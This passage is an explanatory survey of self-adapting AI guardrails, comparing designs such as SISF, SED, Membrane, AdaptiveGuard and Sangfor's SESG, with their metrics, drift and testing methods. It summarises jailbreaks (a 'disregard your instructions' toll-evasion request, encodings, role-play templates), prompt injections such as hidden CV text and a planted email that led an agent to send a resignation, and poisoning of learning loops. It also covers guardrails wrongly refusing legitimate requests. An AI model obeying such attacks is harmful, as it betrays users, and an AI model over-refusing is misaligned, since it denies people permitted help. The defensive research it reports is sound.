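# Safety systems that update themselves: how they learn, how they drift, and how their changes can be reviewed

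## What is a self-adapting safety system?

A self-adapting safety system is a set of protections around an AI model. These protections keep changing automatically after release, based on what happens while people use the model. With most protections, a developer trains a filter, tests it, releases it and leaves it alone until the next version is ready. When an attack gets through a self-adapting system, the system records it and uses the record to update its protections, so some hours later they differ from the ones the developer tested. Researchers have published a number of such designs since 2025, under names like "adaptive", "self-evolving" and "self-improving" guardrails. At least one is in commercial use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has been the main source of updates to the guardrail product of Sangfor Technologies,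 a security company, since April 2026.

### Safety layers, jailbreaks and prompt injection

The safety layer is the part of an AI system that decides which requests, outputs or actions to allow. It may be a separate model, a set of rules, or instructions to the main model. A safety layer that is separate from the model it protects is usually called a guardrail. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the common arrangement, in which the guardrail checks the user's request before it reaches the main model, or the answer before the user sees it, and replaces anything it classes as harmful with a stock refusal. The main model has usually had safety training too, so the guardrail is a second line of defence. The guardrail is also easier to change than the main model, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives speed of updating as the reason for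 running separate monitors on top of safety training.

A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes work with the toll-road operator Transurban, whose customer assistant explains invoices and sets up payments. The paper gives the example of a customer who tells the assistant to disregard its instructions and explain, step by step, how to drive through a toll point without paying. Transurban's older assistant could not be jailbroken this way because it offered menus and its designers had written every reply in advance.

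A prompt injection is an instruction that the user never gave, hidden in material that an AI agent reads. An agent is a model that can act, for instance by browsing or sending email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate puts invisible text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may obey. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent this, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no internal boundary between instructions and data. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) took much the same view and concluded that defences have to keep changing.

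### The loop

Engineers had a template for self-adjusting software long before they used it to protect language models. In 2003, Kephart and Chess, two researchers at IBM, proposed that large computer systems should manage themselves according to an administrator's goals. IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) divides the managing component's work into four activities (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) that draw on shared knowledge. Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, applied the scheme to safety layers, and most later designs fit it, whether or not they use its terms.

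In the toll-road example, the system monitors by recording the customer's request and the assistant's answer. The judge then analyses what happened. The judge is the model or person that decides whether an interaction was harmful and so whether the system should learn from it. If the judge finds that the assistant explained how to evade the toll, the system plans by drafting a remedy, such as a rule against requests for ways to avoid a charge. A rule that the system writes for itself after an incident and applies to later requests is called a learned rule. The system executes by checking the next customers' requests against this rule. The knowledge is the store that holds the rules. In Slater's version, one OpenAI model acts as judge, another writes the rules, and the store starts out empty.

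A system may have a write gate between planning and storage, a check that a proposed lesson must pass before the system stores it or trains on it. Passing the check doesn't necessarily mean the lesson is good. Slater's system tests whether a new rule has the right format. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds tests for duplicates and for the size of the store. A correctly formatted rule that blocks the wrong people would pass all of these tests.

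Choi and colleagues also supply a compact notation for the whole arrangement. With *s* for whatever the system has stored, it reads:

$$G(x \mid s_t) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{block}\}, \qquad s_{t+1} = U(s_t, e_t)$$

The guardrail *G* uses its current state *s* to decide on a request *x*. After each experience *e* (the request, what the system did with it, and the judge's verdict), an update procedure *U* turns the old state into a new one. In a fixed guardrail, *s* never changes, so a request gets the same decision a year after release as on the first day, apart from any randomness in the model. In a self-adapting guardrail, the decision can also depend on everything the system has processed since release, most of it from other users. A safety test measures *G* at only one value of *s*, so after five hundred updates its result applies to an earlier version of the system.

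The form of the state varies between systems. In Slater's system it is a list of rules. Each rule is either a text pattern or a reference example with a threshold, and any request close enough to the example triggers the rule. Choi and colleagues store cases, each describing a kind of attack and a similar-looking legitimate request that the guardrail should let through. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) keeps written security policies and adds the most relevant ones to the agent's own instructions, so its safety layer has no separate guardrail. Yang and colleagues, and Ming and colleagues, change the weights, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Sangfor's guardrail went from version 0 to version 6 in this way.

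The choice matters when the system learns a bad lesson. A person can read a learned rule and delete it without touching the others, but nobody can read or delete a single lesson in a retrained model, so the practical remedy is rollback, which means restoring an earlier version. Either way, somebody has to find the bad lesson first, and that depends on provenance, the record of where an instruction, a memory or a training example came from.

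### The case against fixed guardrails

People want adaptation mainly because the manual alternative is slow. At Sangfor, according to Ming and colleagues, one team discovered a new attack, analysts sorted it, annotators labelled new examples, and engineers retrained and redeployed the guardrail. Each threat took a few days to a couple of weeks, and the staff could handle three or four new kinds a month, while new variants of attacks appeared daily. Some gaps were also hard to notice. A guardrail can miss a jailbreak, which puts a familiar harm into an unfamiliar form, but it can also miss an ordinary-looking request about a harm it was never trained on. Ming and colleagues mention a bank where the guardrail had let through requests for help with gambling.

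Yang and colleagues tested how well a fixed guardrail blocks harmful requests when the form of the requests changes. They gave 100 harmful requests in plain English to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, Meta's widely used guardrail, and it blocked 72%. They then disguised the same requests in three ways that the guardrail had not been trained on. It blocked 50% when the requests were wrapped in a template of innocent-looking instructions, 20% when they were hidden in program code, and 12% when they were put through a simple text encoding. The sample is small, with one disguise from each of three families, but the drop from 72% to 12% is far too large to be due to chance.

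An attacker who adjusts to the defence is a harder test. Le and colleagues ran an automated attack called X-Teaming, which revises its approach after each reply, against the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful tasks. The attack succeeded 50% of the time without a guardrail and 39.9% of the time with the guardrail Llama Guard 3. Against a second adaptive attack, the guardrail lowered the success rate only from 98% to 97.9%. It had worked much better against ready-made attack prompts, cutting their success rate from about 26% to 8%. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacker learning from every attempt while the defence retains nothing.

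These numbers overstate the case. Both groups were proposing a replacement for the guardrail they tested, and Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024. The result also varies with the model being protected. On Kimi K3, another model in the same study, Llama Guard 3 cut X-Teaming's success from 28% to 16%. Slater also reports that Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 224 of 520 harmless requests, or 43%, and infers that fixed classifiers tuned to catch everything will refuse too much. But Choi and colleagues measured a false refusal rate of 3.4% for Llama Guard 3 on their own harmless requests. Over-refusal on the scale Slater found seems to be a fault of one product on one test set, and a developer could correct it without self-adaptation.

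A middle option is for developers to make fast, supervised updates. OpenAI trains an attacking model to find new prompt injections against its browser agent, then trains new versions of the agent on the successful attacks and releases them as updates. A developer who can do this quickly has less need for a system that rewrites itself while in use. Automatic updates should therefore be compared with fast supervised ones, since a guardrail unchanged since 2024 is a weak baseline for either.

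Adaptation also doesn't help if the system learns the wrong thing from an attack. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. If a system responds to each incident only by adding a phrase to a list, a new wording can always get past it. The obvious improvement is to store a numerical summary of the attack's meaning and compare new requests with it. A tool called Rebuff tried this early. The company Protect AI released it as open source in October 2023, according to Dark Reading's *Protect AI Releases 3 AI/ML Security Tools as Open Source* (2023). Rebuff's *Self-hardening prompt injection detector* describes four layers of defence: simple filters, a model that looks for attacks, a database of past attacks, and a secret marker placed in the prompt. If the marker appeared in the output, the tool counted the request as a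 successful attack and stored it so that it could recognise similar ones. This made Rebuff a simple but complete example of the adaptation loop. Its developers called it a prototype, and it never went beyond that stage. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the last code change in August 2024. According to AppSec Santa, a guide to security tools, the project was archived on 16 May 2025 and no longer has active maintainers.

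### Measuring a safety layer

Most of the evidence in this field is reported as two rates. One is the attack success rate, the share of harmful attempts that get through. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail lets it pass and the main model then produces something harmful, and they measure the guardrail separately. Llama Guard caught 12% of the encoded requests described above and missed 88%, but the attack success rate could have been much lower than 88%, because the model behind it might have refused many of the missed requests or failed to decode them.

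The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses; papers on guardrails often call it the false positive rate. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives a good example of a legitimate request that a system might refuse, from a student who asks how not to "bomb" a test at school. Neither the false refusal rate nor the attack success rate is useful alone. As Le and colleagues point out, a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

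To get a single number, researchers combine two quantities into an F1 score, and two different scores go by that name. The standard one uses precision *P*, the share of blocked requests that really were harmful, and recall *R*, the share of harmful requests that the system blocked. Choi and colleagues instead take the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of legitimate requests admitted. With ASR for the attack success rate and FRR for the false refusal rate, the two are:

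$$F1_{\text{standard}} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \qquad\qquad F1_{\text{Choi}} = \frac{2(1-\text{ASR})(1-\text{FRR})}{(1-\text{ASR})+(1-\text{FRR})}$$

The two versions of F1 can give very different scores. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and legitimate requests, a filter that blocks everything gets 67% on the standard version and zero on the one Choi and colleagues use. Slater's counts for Llama Guard 4 (479 of 520 attacks caught, 224 of 520 harmless requests flagged) give 78% on the standard version and 70% on the other. Adding legitimate requests to a test also lowers the standard score, even if the guardrail's error rates stay the same, but doesn't lower the other score. F1 scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the reader knows which formula and mix of requests each paper used.

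### A worked example of drift

Drift is unintended change in behaviour over successive updates, measured against a fixed earlier version. To detect it, a developer needs to test every version on the same collection of harmful and legitimate requests, called a reference set. In the following example, with invented figures, the reference set has 500 requests of each kind, and the developer compares version 0, the one released, with version 5.

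| Requests | Version 0 blocks | Newly blocked | Newly admitted | Version 5 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 harmful | 450 | 40 | 10 | 480 |
| 500 legitimate | 20 | 30 | 5 | 45 |

If every harmful request that passes the guardrail counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate has fallen from 10% to 4%, but the false refusal rate has risen from 4% to 9%. Both F1 scores have gone up slightly, the standard one from 92.8% to 93.7% and the other from 92.9% to 93.4%. A developer who tracked only one of the F1 scores would report progress, even though the system now refuses more than twice as many legitimate requests.

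Version 5 blocks 30 more harmful requests and 25 more legitimate ones than version 0, a net increase of 55. But 85 verdicts changed (40 + 10 + 30 + 5), which is 8.5% of the 1,000 requests. The totals leave out the other 30 changes because they cancelled each other out. Those 30 include 10 harmful requests that version 0 blocked and version 5 allows, and only a request-by-request comparison will find them.

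Only part of the 8.5% is drift, because 45 of the changes corrected mistakes, which was presumably the purpose of the updates. The other 40 are new mistakes. Version 0 made 70 errors on the reference set and version 5 makes 65, so five rounds of learning produced a net gain of five correct verdicts. Most of the users who are now wrongly refused were not wrongly refused before.

A self-adapting safety layer carries three main risks. It can drift towards refusing too much or too little through a series of updates that each looked reasonable. Hostile users can poison it by supplying experience or feedback that teaches it to behave as they want. Changes can also go into service without being checked, including unreviewed hardening, where an update makes the layer block more and nobody has looked at what else it blocks.

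## How do these systems learn from use?

A self-adapting safety layer can learn by writing rules, storing cases or retraining a model. The easiest way to compare these designs is to follow the same incident through each. Suppose a customer gets the toll-road assistant to explain how to drive through a toll point without paying. Later, another customer asks, "Can I drive through a toll point without a tag and pay online afterwards?" (A tag is the device in the car that records the toll.) The two requests share most of their words, but only the first is harmful. Ideally, the system would learn to refuse requests like the first while still answering the second. The developers didn't test their designs on these requests, so the example only illustrates the procedures they describe.

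### Learned rules

Slater's system, the Self-Improving Safety Framework (SISF), has one check before the main model and another after it. The first check compares each request with the learned rules. At the start there are none, so the toll request reaches the main model, which writes an answer. The second check uses GPT-4o as a judge. It reads the request and the answer before the customer sees anything, and returns a verdict, a category of failure and its reasoning. If it finds a breach, the system withholds the answer, so the first customer gets no help even though the system has no learned rules yet.

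The system then sends the request, the answer and the judge's reasoning to GPT-4 Turbo, which takes about two seconds to write a rule. GPT-4 Turbo can write a text pattern, which suits attacks with telltale wording, or a similarity rule, which suits attacks disguised as a story or role-play. A similarity rule compares requests by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing their meaning. The published examples require a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 or 0.90, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

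The rule takes effect as soon as it is written, without human approval. If GPT-4 Turbo returns something in the wrong format, the system creates a similarity rule with a threshold of 0.95 instead, so every breach that the judge finds should produce a rule. Operators can review the rules and switch them off in a dashboard, but by then the rules already affect customers.

For the toll request, GPT-4 Turbo might write a pattern that blocks "drive" followed closely by "toll" and then "without". This would block the original request and many rewordings of it, but also the customer's question about the tag. One of Slater's own examples has the same weakness. After the request "Teach children how to access and use firearms", the system wrote a pattern that matches "teach", "instruct" or "show", then "children" or "kids" within 20 characters, then "firearm", "gun" or "weapon" within another 20. A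 parent who asks how to teach children never to touch a gun would trigger it.

The loop can't correct this kind of mistake by itself. The judge only receives requests that the rules let through, so once a rule blocks the tag question, no part of the system checks whether the block was right. SISF also has no procedure for removing rules. Slater suggests counting how often each rule fires and retiring the ones that no longer match anything, but a rule that blocks a common legitimate question would fire often, so this method would keep it.

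SISF learns less than it may seem to. Its judge, GPT-4o, can already recognise harmful answers, and Slater notes that few attacks would succeed even with the learned rules switched off. The rules save time and money, because checking them takes 11 to 15 milliseconds, while the judge takes about a second and needs a call to an outside service. SISF therefore replaces a slow judgement about one request and its answer with a fast rule that checks only the request and applies to everyone.

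Self-Evolving Defense (SED), by Le and colleagues, also writes rules, but the agent receives them as prose instructions and has to interpret them. After the agent finishes a task, a judge reads the whole record, including the request, every action and everything the agent's tools returned. This helps with agents because a single action can look like a normal step in the user's task even when the task itself is harmful. But because the judge reads the record only after the task is finished, the first customer would still get the explanation of how to evade the toll, and SED could only protect against later attempts.

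The judge is a separate call to the same base model that runs the agent, so it may miss the same harms the agent misses. If the model does not classify explaining how to evade a toll as harmful, it may answer the customer and then rate its own answer as harmless, in which case SED learns nothing. Le and colleagues did not test how much a different judge would help.

When the judge finds harm, it describes the harm and how the agent failed, and picks out the evidence. SED stores this record, and another call to a model turns it into at most three policies. Each policy has a name, a description, a scope, lists of conditions to detect and responses to give, and a note on how the harm came about. For the toll request, the scope might be questions about passing toll points, the condition that the user wants a way to avoid paying, and the response to refuse and explain how to pay. An agent that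 read this policy carefully would see that the tag question falls within its scope but doesn't meet the condition.

SED's standard introduction to the policies encourages this kind of reading by telling the agent to apply a policy only if the request is within its scope and the harmful content is actually present. It also warns that a fictional framing or an urgent tone is not enough reason to refuse. Policies about prompt injection need a different response, because the user has done nothing wrong. If a bill contains a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger, the agent should ignore the instruction and continue handling the bill.

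SED doesn't store harmless or refused episodes. In one test with a coding agent, the judge found 96 of 1,424 episodes harmful. SED made 23 policies from those 96 and stored nothing from the rest. The tag question is a legitimate request that resembles an attack, but SED keeps no example of it if the agent answers properly, and no record of the mistake if the agent wrongly refuses.

To stop the policies from piling up, SED organises them in a tree. Suppose another customer gets the agent to explain how to hide a number plate from the toll cameras, and SED writes a policy about it. It compares the new policy's name with the names already in the tree and finds the five closest. If even the closest has a similarity below 0.55, the new policy stands on its own. Otherwise, a model chooses one of four operations:

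- **Merge:** the new policy repeats an existing one, so SED combines them.
- **Promote:** the new policy is more general than an existing one, so it becomes that policy's parent.
- **Group:** the new policy belongs with some existing ones, so SED files it with them and, if necessary, rewrites their shared parent to cover the whole family.
- **Add:** the new policy starts a family of its own.

Grouping could put the number-plate policy and the toll-point policy under a parent policy about evading tolls. The agent can apply the parent by itself, so it might catch a third trick that neither narrower policy describes. This is how SED generalises beyond the attacks it has seen. But the parent is a model's guess about what the incidents behind the narrower policies have in common, and if that guess is too broad, the parent may also cover legitimate questions.

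SED selects policies for a new request by comparing the request with the full text of each policy. It picks three, with no more than two from the same family, and adds the parent of each. The limit keeps the agent's instructions short, but a well-written policy has no effect when the search ranks other policies above it. To find out why SED failed to stop an attack, a reviewer therefore has to check which policies the agent received as well as which ones were in the store.

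### Stored cases

Membrane, by Choi and colleagues, stores each case as a "cell" with one set of conditions for blocking requests and another for allowing them. With a cell for the toll incident, the guardrail might block requests for a way to pass a toll point without paying, but allow questions about paying without a tag or finding a toll-free route.

A cell also records the attacker's strategy, the action requested and the harm intended. There are eight listed strategies, including persuasion, role-play, encoding the request, and splitting it into parts that look innocent separately, plus a category for anything else. Choi and colleagues want a lesson about one topic to help with others. For example, a cell about someone who poses as a road-safety researcher to learn how to evade tolls might also help against someone who uses the same pretext to ask about weapons. When Membrane protects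 an agent, the cell also describes the type of action and when it is safe.

Membrane learns from pairs of requests, each made up of a harmful request and a legitimate counterpart. The judge determines whether the guardrail let the harmful request through, refused the legitimate one, or handled both correctly. A model called the planner then uses the verdict and the most relevant existing cells to decide whether to create, update or delete a cell, or do nothing. If no cell covers toll evasion, the planner creates one. If the guardrail later refuses the tag question, the planner can widen the permitting conditions or delete a cell that misled the guardrail. Neither SISF nor SED can learn from a wrongful refusal in this way.

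A second model, the writer, then drafts the content of the cell. The draft goes to the validator, an ordinary program that acts as the write gate and limits the memory to 200 cells. A cell that passes becomes available immediately, with no trial period. The program, not the writer, sets how much weight a cell gets in later searches, which limits the effect of a badly written cell.

For each new request, Membrane retrieves the 15 cells with the closest embeddings. Another model call labels each cell as relevant, possibly relevant or irrelevant, and normally discards the irrelevant ones. The guardrail considers the remaining cells with the request, but they don't dictate what it decides. A stored cell is therefore closer to advice than to a SISF rule, which blocks automatically. If the question about the tag retrieves the toll-evasion cell, the guardrail can compare the question with both halves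 of the cell to determine which one fits.

The main practical difficulty is finding an attack's legitimate counterpart, the harmless question that most resembles it. In real use, nobody supplies one. In the experiments, one benchmark came with counterparts, and a large language model wrote them for the other. Even when Choi and colleagues simulated live traffic, they took the counterparts from these prepared pairs. They name writing counterparts during use as the next step. Until someone tests that step, the evidence for Membrane comes from experiments in which the system was given the counterparts.

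Many of the counterparts were also easy to tell apart from attacks. Three of the paper's authors rated 100 of the model-written counterparts from 1 to 5 on how harmful they looked, and the average was 1.23. The tag question is probably harder than most of them. Membrane's pairing is still sensible because it gives the guardrail a basis for allowing some requests. But the quality of the permitting conditions depends on how close the counterpart is to the attack, and the system learns little about where the boundary lies from an easy counterpart.

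### Retrained models

AdaptiveGuard, by Yang and colleagues, changes the guardrail's weights. The guardrail is a small classifier built on GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, and it learns when a request looks unlike its training data. It first converts the request *x* into a list of numbers, *f(x)*, taken from one of its inner layers. It then measures how far this is from the average safe request and the average unsafe request in its training data, and takes the smaller distance:

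$$d(x) = \min_{c \,\in\, \{\text{safe},\, \text{unsafe}\}} \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for class *c*, and $\Sigma$ describes how the training requests vary around their class averages. This measure, called the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to differences in directions where the training requests vary little. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system flags the request and updates the model on it. The update uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

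The toll request might never trigger an update. AdaptiveGuard was trained on short requests in plain English, and the toll request is also in plain English, so it may look familiar even if the guardrail wrongly allows it. The same request in Base64, a simple text encoding, would look very different, and the system could learn from it. AdaptiveGuard is therefore better suited to learning new disguises than new kinds of harm. When Ming and colleagues tried it on two new categories of misinformation, both written as ordinary text, the detector never fired, so the guardrail never adapted.

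The opposite problem is that unusual requests are often harmless. The version that worked best sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training distances, so about 1% of requests like those in the training data will exceed it. A service with 10,000 such requests a day would flag about 100 of them, even if nobody attacked it. The update step that Yang and colleagues describe doesn't include a way to decide which flagged requests are harmful. Their experiments didn't require one because every request used for an update was a known jailbreak.

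One of the ten disguises in the AdaptiveGuard experiments was translation into Zulu. A customer's ordinary request in Zulu could also look unlike the training data, and if AdaptiveGuard treated every flagged request as an attack, it would learn to block Zulu. A judge could prevent this, but AdaptiveGuard would then depend on the judge's accuracy, as SISF and SED do.

Sangfor's system, Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), has a human step between detection and learning. According to Ming and colleagues, a round of learning can begin with either a new jailbreak technique or a new kind of harm. For new jailbreak techniques, Sangfor's security team collects examples from customers, its own attack exercises, research papers and security forums, then describes the technique and supplies at least 30 examples. For new kinds of harm, most cases come from customers, but an automatic novelty score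 helps find cases nobody has reported.

The novelty score compares the meaning of a conversation with the guardrail's training data. A separate model produces an embedding, $\phi(x)$, and the system finds the ten training examples closest to it:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{x' \in \text{NN}_{10}(x)} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\bigr)$$

The score is the average cosine distance from the new conversation to those ten neighbours, so an average similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1. To set the threshold, the system scores each training example against the others and takes the 99th percentile. It groups new conversations that score above the threshold and sends a group to the security team once it has at least 30 members. The team decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. After each retraining, the system recalculates the threshold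 so that a topic it has learned no longer counts as new.

At Sangfor, thirty similar toll-evasion requests or a complaint from the toll company might start a round of learning, but a single request wouldn't. This makes SESG slower to react than SISF, which writes a rule after one incident, but it means a person has confirmed that the threat is real. Ming and colleagues say they keep this step because it makes the loop harder to poison.

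Once the team confirms a threat, SESG writes about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half legitimate. For a new jailbreak technique, a model works out the rules for disguising a request and applies them to existing requests across ten categories of harm. It also disguises legitimate requests, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to treat the disguise itself as harmful. For a new kind of harm, such as toll evasion, the model writes varied harmful requests and legitimate requests on the same topic, like the tag question. Unlike Membrane, SESG writes these legitimate counterparts as part of its normal operation, and it has hours to do so.

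Further automatic checks look for badly formatted or wrongly labelled examples and send them back for repair. SESG then rebalances the batch around the errors of the current guardrail. It runs the guardrail eight times on each example, with some randomness, and calls the example hard if the guardrail makes any mistake or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The rest are easy. It keeps every hard example and some of the easy ones. If $H_y$ and $E_y$ are the numbers of hard and easy examples with label *y* (harmful or legitimate), the number it keeps is:

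$$n_y = H_y + \min(\rho_y H_y,\; E_y)$$

The value of $\rho_y$ is 0.5 for the label that the guardrail handles better and 0.25 for the other. The round on role-play jailbreaks shows what this does. The original guardrail wrongly blocked 67% of legitimate role-play requests, so it needed to learn mainly from legitimate examples. The totals that Ming and colleagues report imply about the following numbers:

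| Label | Hard examples, all kept | Easy examples kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1,104 | 276 | 1,380 |
| Harmful | 570 | 285 | 855 |

The batch began with roughly equal numbers of each label and ended with about 60% more legitimate examples than harmful ones. "Rebalancing" here means making the labels uneven to correct the guardrail's errors. The easy examples limit the correction and help the guardrail retain what it already does well. Results were worse without them in both rounds that Ming and colleagues examined.

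The method depends heavily on correct labels. Suppose the generator writes a legitimate question about tags but labels it harmful, and the checks miss the mistake. If the current guardrail correctly allows the question, SESG will count this as an error, class the example as hard and always keep it, while it might drop an easy example with a correct label. Rebalancing can therefore increase the share of mislabelled examples as well as useful ones, which makes the earlier checks more important. After rebalancing, SESG retrains the guardrail and tests it before release.

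### Where the lessons come from

The designs also differ in who supplies the experience. SISF, SED and AdaptiveGuard learn from live traffic, meaning the requests that users send and, for SISF and SED, what the model did with them. Live traffic contains the attacks people use, including ones no developer thought of. But it arrives without labels, so the system must rely on its judge. Anyone who can send a request can also influence what the system learns, and the first examples of a new attack may do harm before the system learns from them, as happens in SED.

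Developers can avoid some of these problems by generating attacks themselves. HASTE (Hard-negative Attack Sample Training Engine) repeatedly generates malicious prompts and looks for hard negatives, the ones that a detector wrongly passes as harmless. It uses them as starting points for further attacks and as training data for the next version of the detector. Like SESG's rebalancing, HASTE concentrates on what the current model gets wrong, but it doesn't have to wait for an attacker to find the weakness.

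OpenAI uses the same general approach to harden the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trains a language model to act as the attacker, using reinforcement learning to reward it for prompt injections that work. The attacker tests a draft injection in a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would reason and act, and can revise it several times before finalizing it. In one published example, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation instead. OpenAI retrains the agent on successful attacks and also uses them to improve its monitors and the agent's safety instructions.

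Google describes a continuous process for protecting Gemini in Workspace, its set of office products, against prompt injection. The process draws on more sources than OpenAI's automated attacker. Google's staff and automated tools look for attacks, outside researchers report them for rewards, and the company follows public research. Google then generates variations on these attacks and uses them to improve several layers of defence, including fixed rules, classifiers and the model itself.

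With generated attacks, the developer knows where each example came from and what the attacker was trying to do, so the label is usually more reliable than a judge's verdict on live traffic. The developer can also test an update before releasing it to users. But generated attacks have limited coverage. An automated attacker tends to find attacks that resemble the ones it was built or rewarded to find, and testing on those attacks reveals little about which legitimate requests the new version will refuse. The developer has to collect legitimate requests separately, as Sangfor does when it writes legitimate counterparts.

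User feedback can fill part of this gap. The customer who asks about the tag knows that the question was legitimate, and a complaint would give the system information that SISF's judge never receives. Sangfor already uses feedback from its business customers, such as the bank that reported gambling requests. Known customers with contracts are fairly trustworthy, and the security team still checks their reports. Feedback from anonymous users is harder to use, because an attacker can also complain that a refusal was wrong. If the system learned directly from such complaints, attackers could help shape its rules.

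Most systems combine these sources. Le and colleagues allow SED to start with policies based on earlier attacks, so it isn't defenceless on the first day, and Choi and colleagues fill Membrane's memory using prepared attacks before testing it. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "self-evolving" how much of a system's knowledge came from its users. The table below compares the designs. "No required step" means the learning loop can run without a person, although an operator could still inspect it.

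| System | What changes | Who judges | Where a human acts | Can a person read the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISF | Text patterns and similarity rules | GPT-4o | Can switch off a rule after it goes live | Patterns, yes; similarity rules consist mostly of numbers |
| SED | Written policies added to the agent's instructions | A separate call to the agent's own base model | No required step | Yes |
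| Membrane | Cells with conditions for blocking and permitting | In the live-traffic tests, a model from a different family than the guardrail | No required step | Yes |
| AdaptiveGuard | A small set of added weights | No separate judge; unusual requests trigger updates | No required step | No |
| SESG | All the guardrail's weights | Sangfor's security team confirms the threat; models check the training labels | Confirms each threat and takes over if the loop fails | The training examples, yes; the weights, no |
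| HASTE | The detector's weights | The generator intends every attack to be malicious, so the label comes with it | The developer runs the loop and decides what to release | The attacks, yes; the weights, no |
| OpenAI's Atlas process | The agent's weights, monitors and safety instructions | A simulator shows whether each attack works | OpenAI's staff develop and release updates | The attacks and instructions, yes; the weights, no |
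| Google's Workspace process | Fixed rules, classifiers and the model | Google's staff and automated tests | Google's staff collect attacks and refine the defences | The rules, yes; the weights, no |

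## Do they get better the longer they are used?

Promptfoo, which sells security testing for AI applications, is one company that claims its guardrails improve with use. On its product page, *AI Guardrails that learn & adapt*, it advertises "Guardrails that get smarter over time" and says its feedback loop makes them stronger "with every attempted breach". The page gives no measurements to support this.

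Promptfoo's *Adaptive Guardrails* documentation describes a narrower process. The customer first runs a red team scan, in which software attacks the customer's application to find weaknesses. A language model turns the successful attacks into policies, and the guardrail checks users' requests against those policies. After a later scan, someone has to start a regeneration by hand, which replaces the generated policies and keeps the ones people wrote. Promptfoo also says the guardrail needs more red team testing before it can detect entirely new types of attack.

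The "attempted breaches" are therefore mostly the customer's own test attacks. A real attack can lead to a new policy, but only if an operator notices the attack and adds one. This kind of guardrail improves through testing, and use alone doesn't change it. If nobody ran another scan or edited the policies, it would have the same policies after a million requests as on its first day. An advantage of this design is that operators can try out new policies before saving them.

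### What a fair test needs

Suppose the toll-road assistant's guardrail blocks 70% of attacks in January and 85% in June. It may have learned something in between, but the attackers in June may also have been less skilled. To tell these explanations apart, a tester can run a frozen copy, which is the same guardrail with learning switched off, on the same requests. In the notation introduced earlier, the frozen copy stays in its starting state $s_0$ while the learning copy moves on to $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on. Let $\ell(x, s)$ be 1 if a guardrail in state *s* makes the wrong decision on request *x*, and 0 if it makes the right one. Over *T* requests, the gain from learning is:

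$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[\ell(x_t, s_0) - \ell(x_t, s_t)\bigr]$$

A positive gain means the learning copy made fewer mistakes than the frozen one. The tester should calculate the gain separately for harmful and legitimate requests, because a gain on one can hide a loss on the other.

The learning copy also has to decide on request $x_t$ before learning from it, using only lessons from earlier requests. Researchers call this a prequential or test-then-learn protocol. Without it, a system that stored every attack and looked for exact copies could score 100% and still be unable to stop a new one.

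A test can also mislead even when no request appears twice, because many jailbreaks are templates. The attacker writes one long role-play prompt and puts a different harmful request into it each time. If some of these prompts go into the system's memory and the rest go into the test, the system only has to recognise the template. The result is useful if attackers keep reusing that template, but it is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of attack. To measure that, a tester has to keep the whole family of attacks used in the test out of the system's training.

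*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the fastest improvements in the field. The system's first check compares each new request with the most similar prompts in a database of jailbreaks. A second check examines the main model's answers. When the second check catches an attack that the first missed, the system adds the request to the database. The first check detected 3.3% of attacks when the database was empty. After about 90 attack prompts, it detected 80% on average over three runs.

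The starting figure was only 3.3% because the database was empty. The rapid rise to 80% came largely from attacks with fixed templates, and for several of these, detection approached 100% after only a few examples. Detection was much weaker on PAIR and TAP, two attacks in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. Chang and colleagues do not describe a separate set of test attacks for this run or report its false refusal rate. The experiment shows that a database quickly learns to recognise attacks that look alike, which is less than the overall rise suggests.

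Chang and colleagues' main results raise a similar problem. Before those tests, they filled the database with about 2,400 prompts from three public collections. The system then caught every example of AIM and DevMode, two well-known role-play templates. But the database probably contained both templates already, because the researchers attribute them to the same research that produced one of the collections. This version had an acceptable false refusal rate of 1.6% on 1,000 legitimate prompts, but its data came from public datasets and research papers, not from its own users.

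### Live learning against a frozen copy

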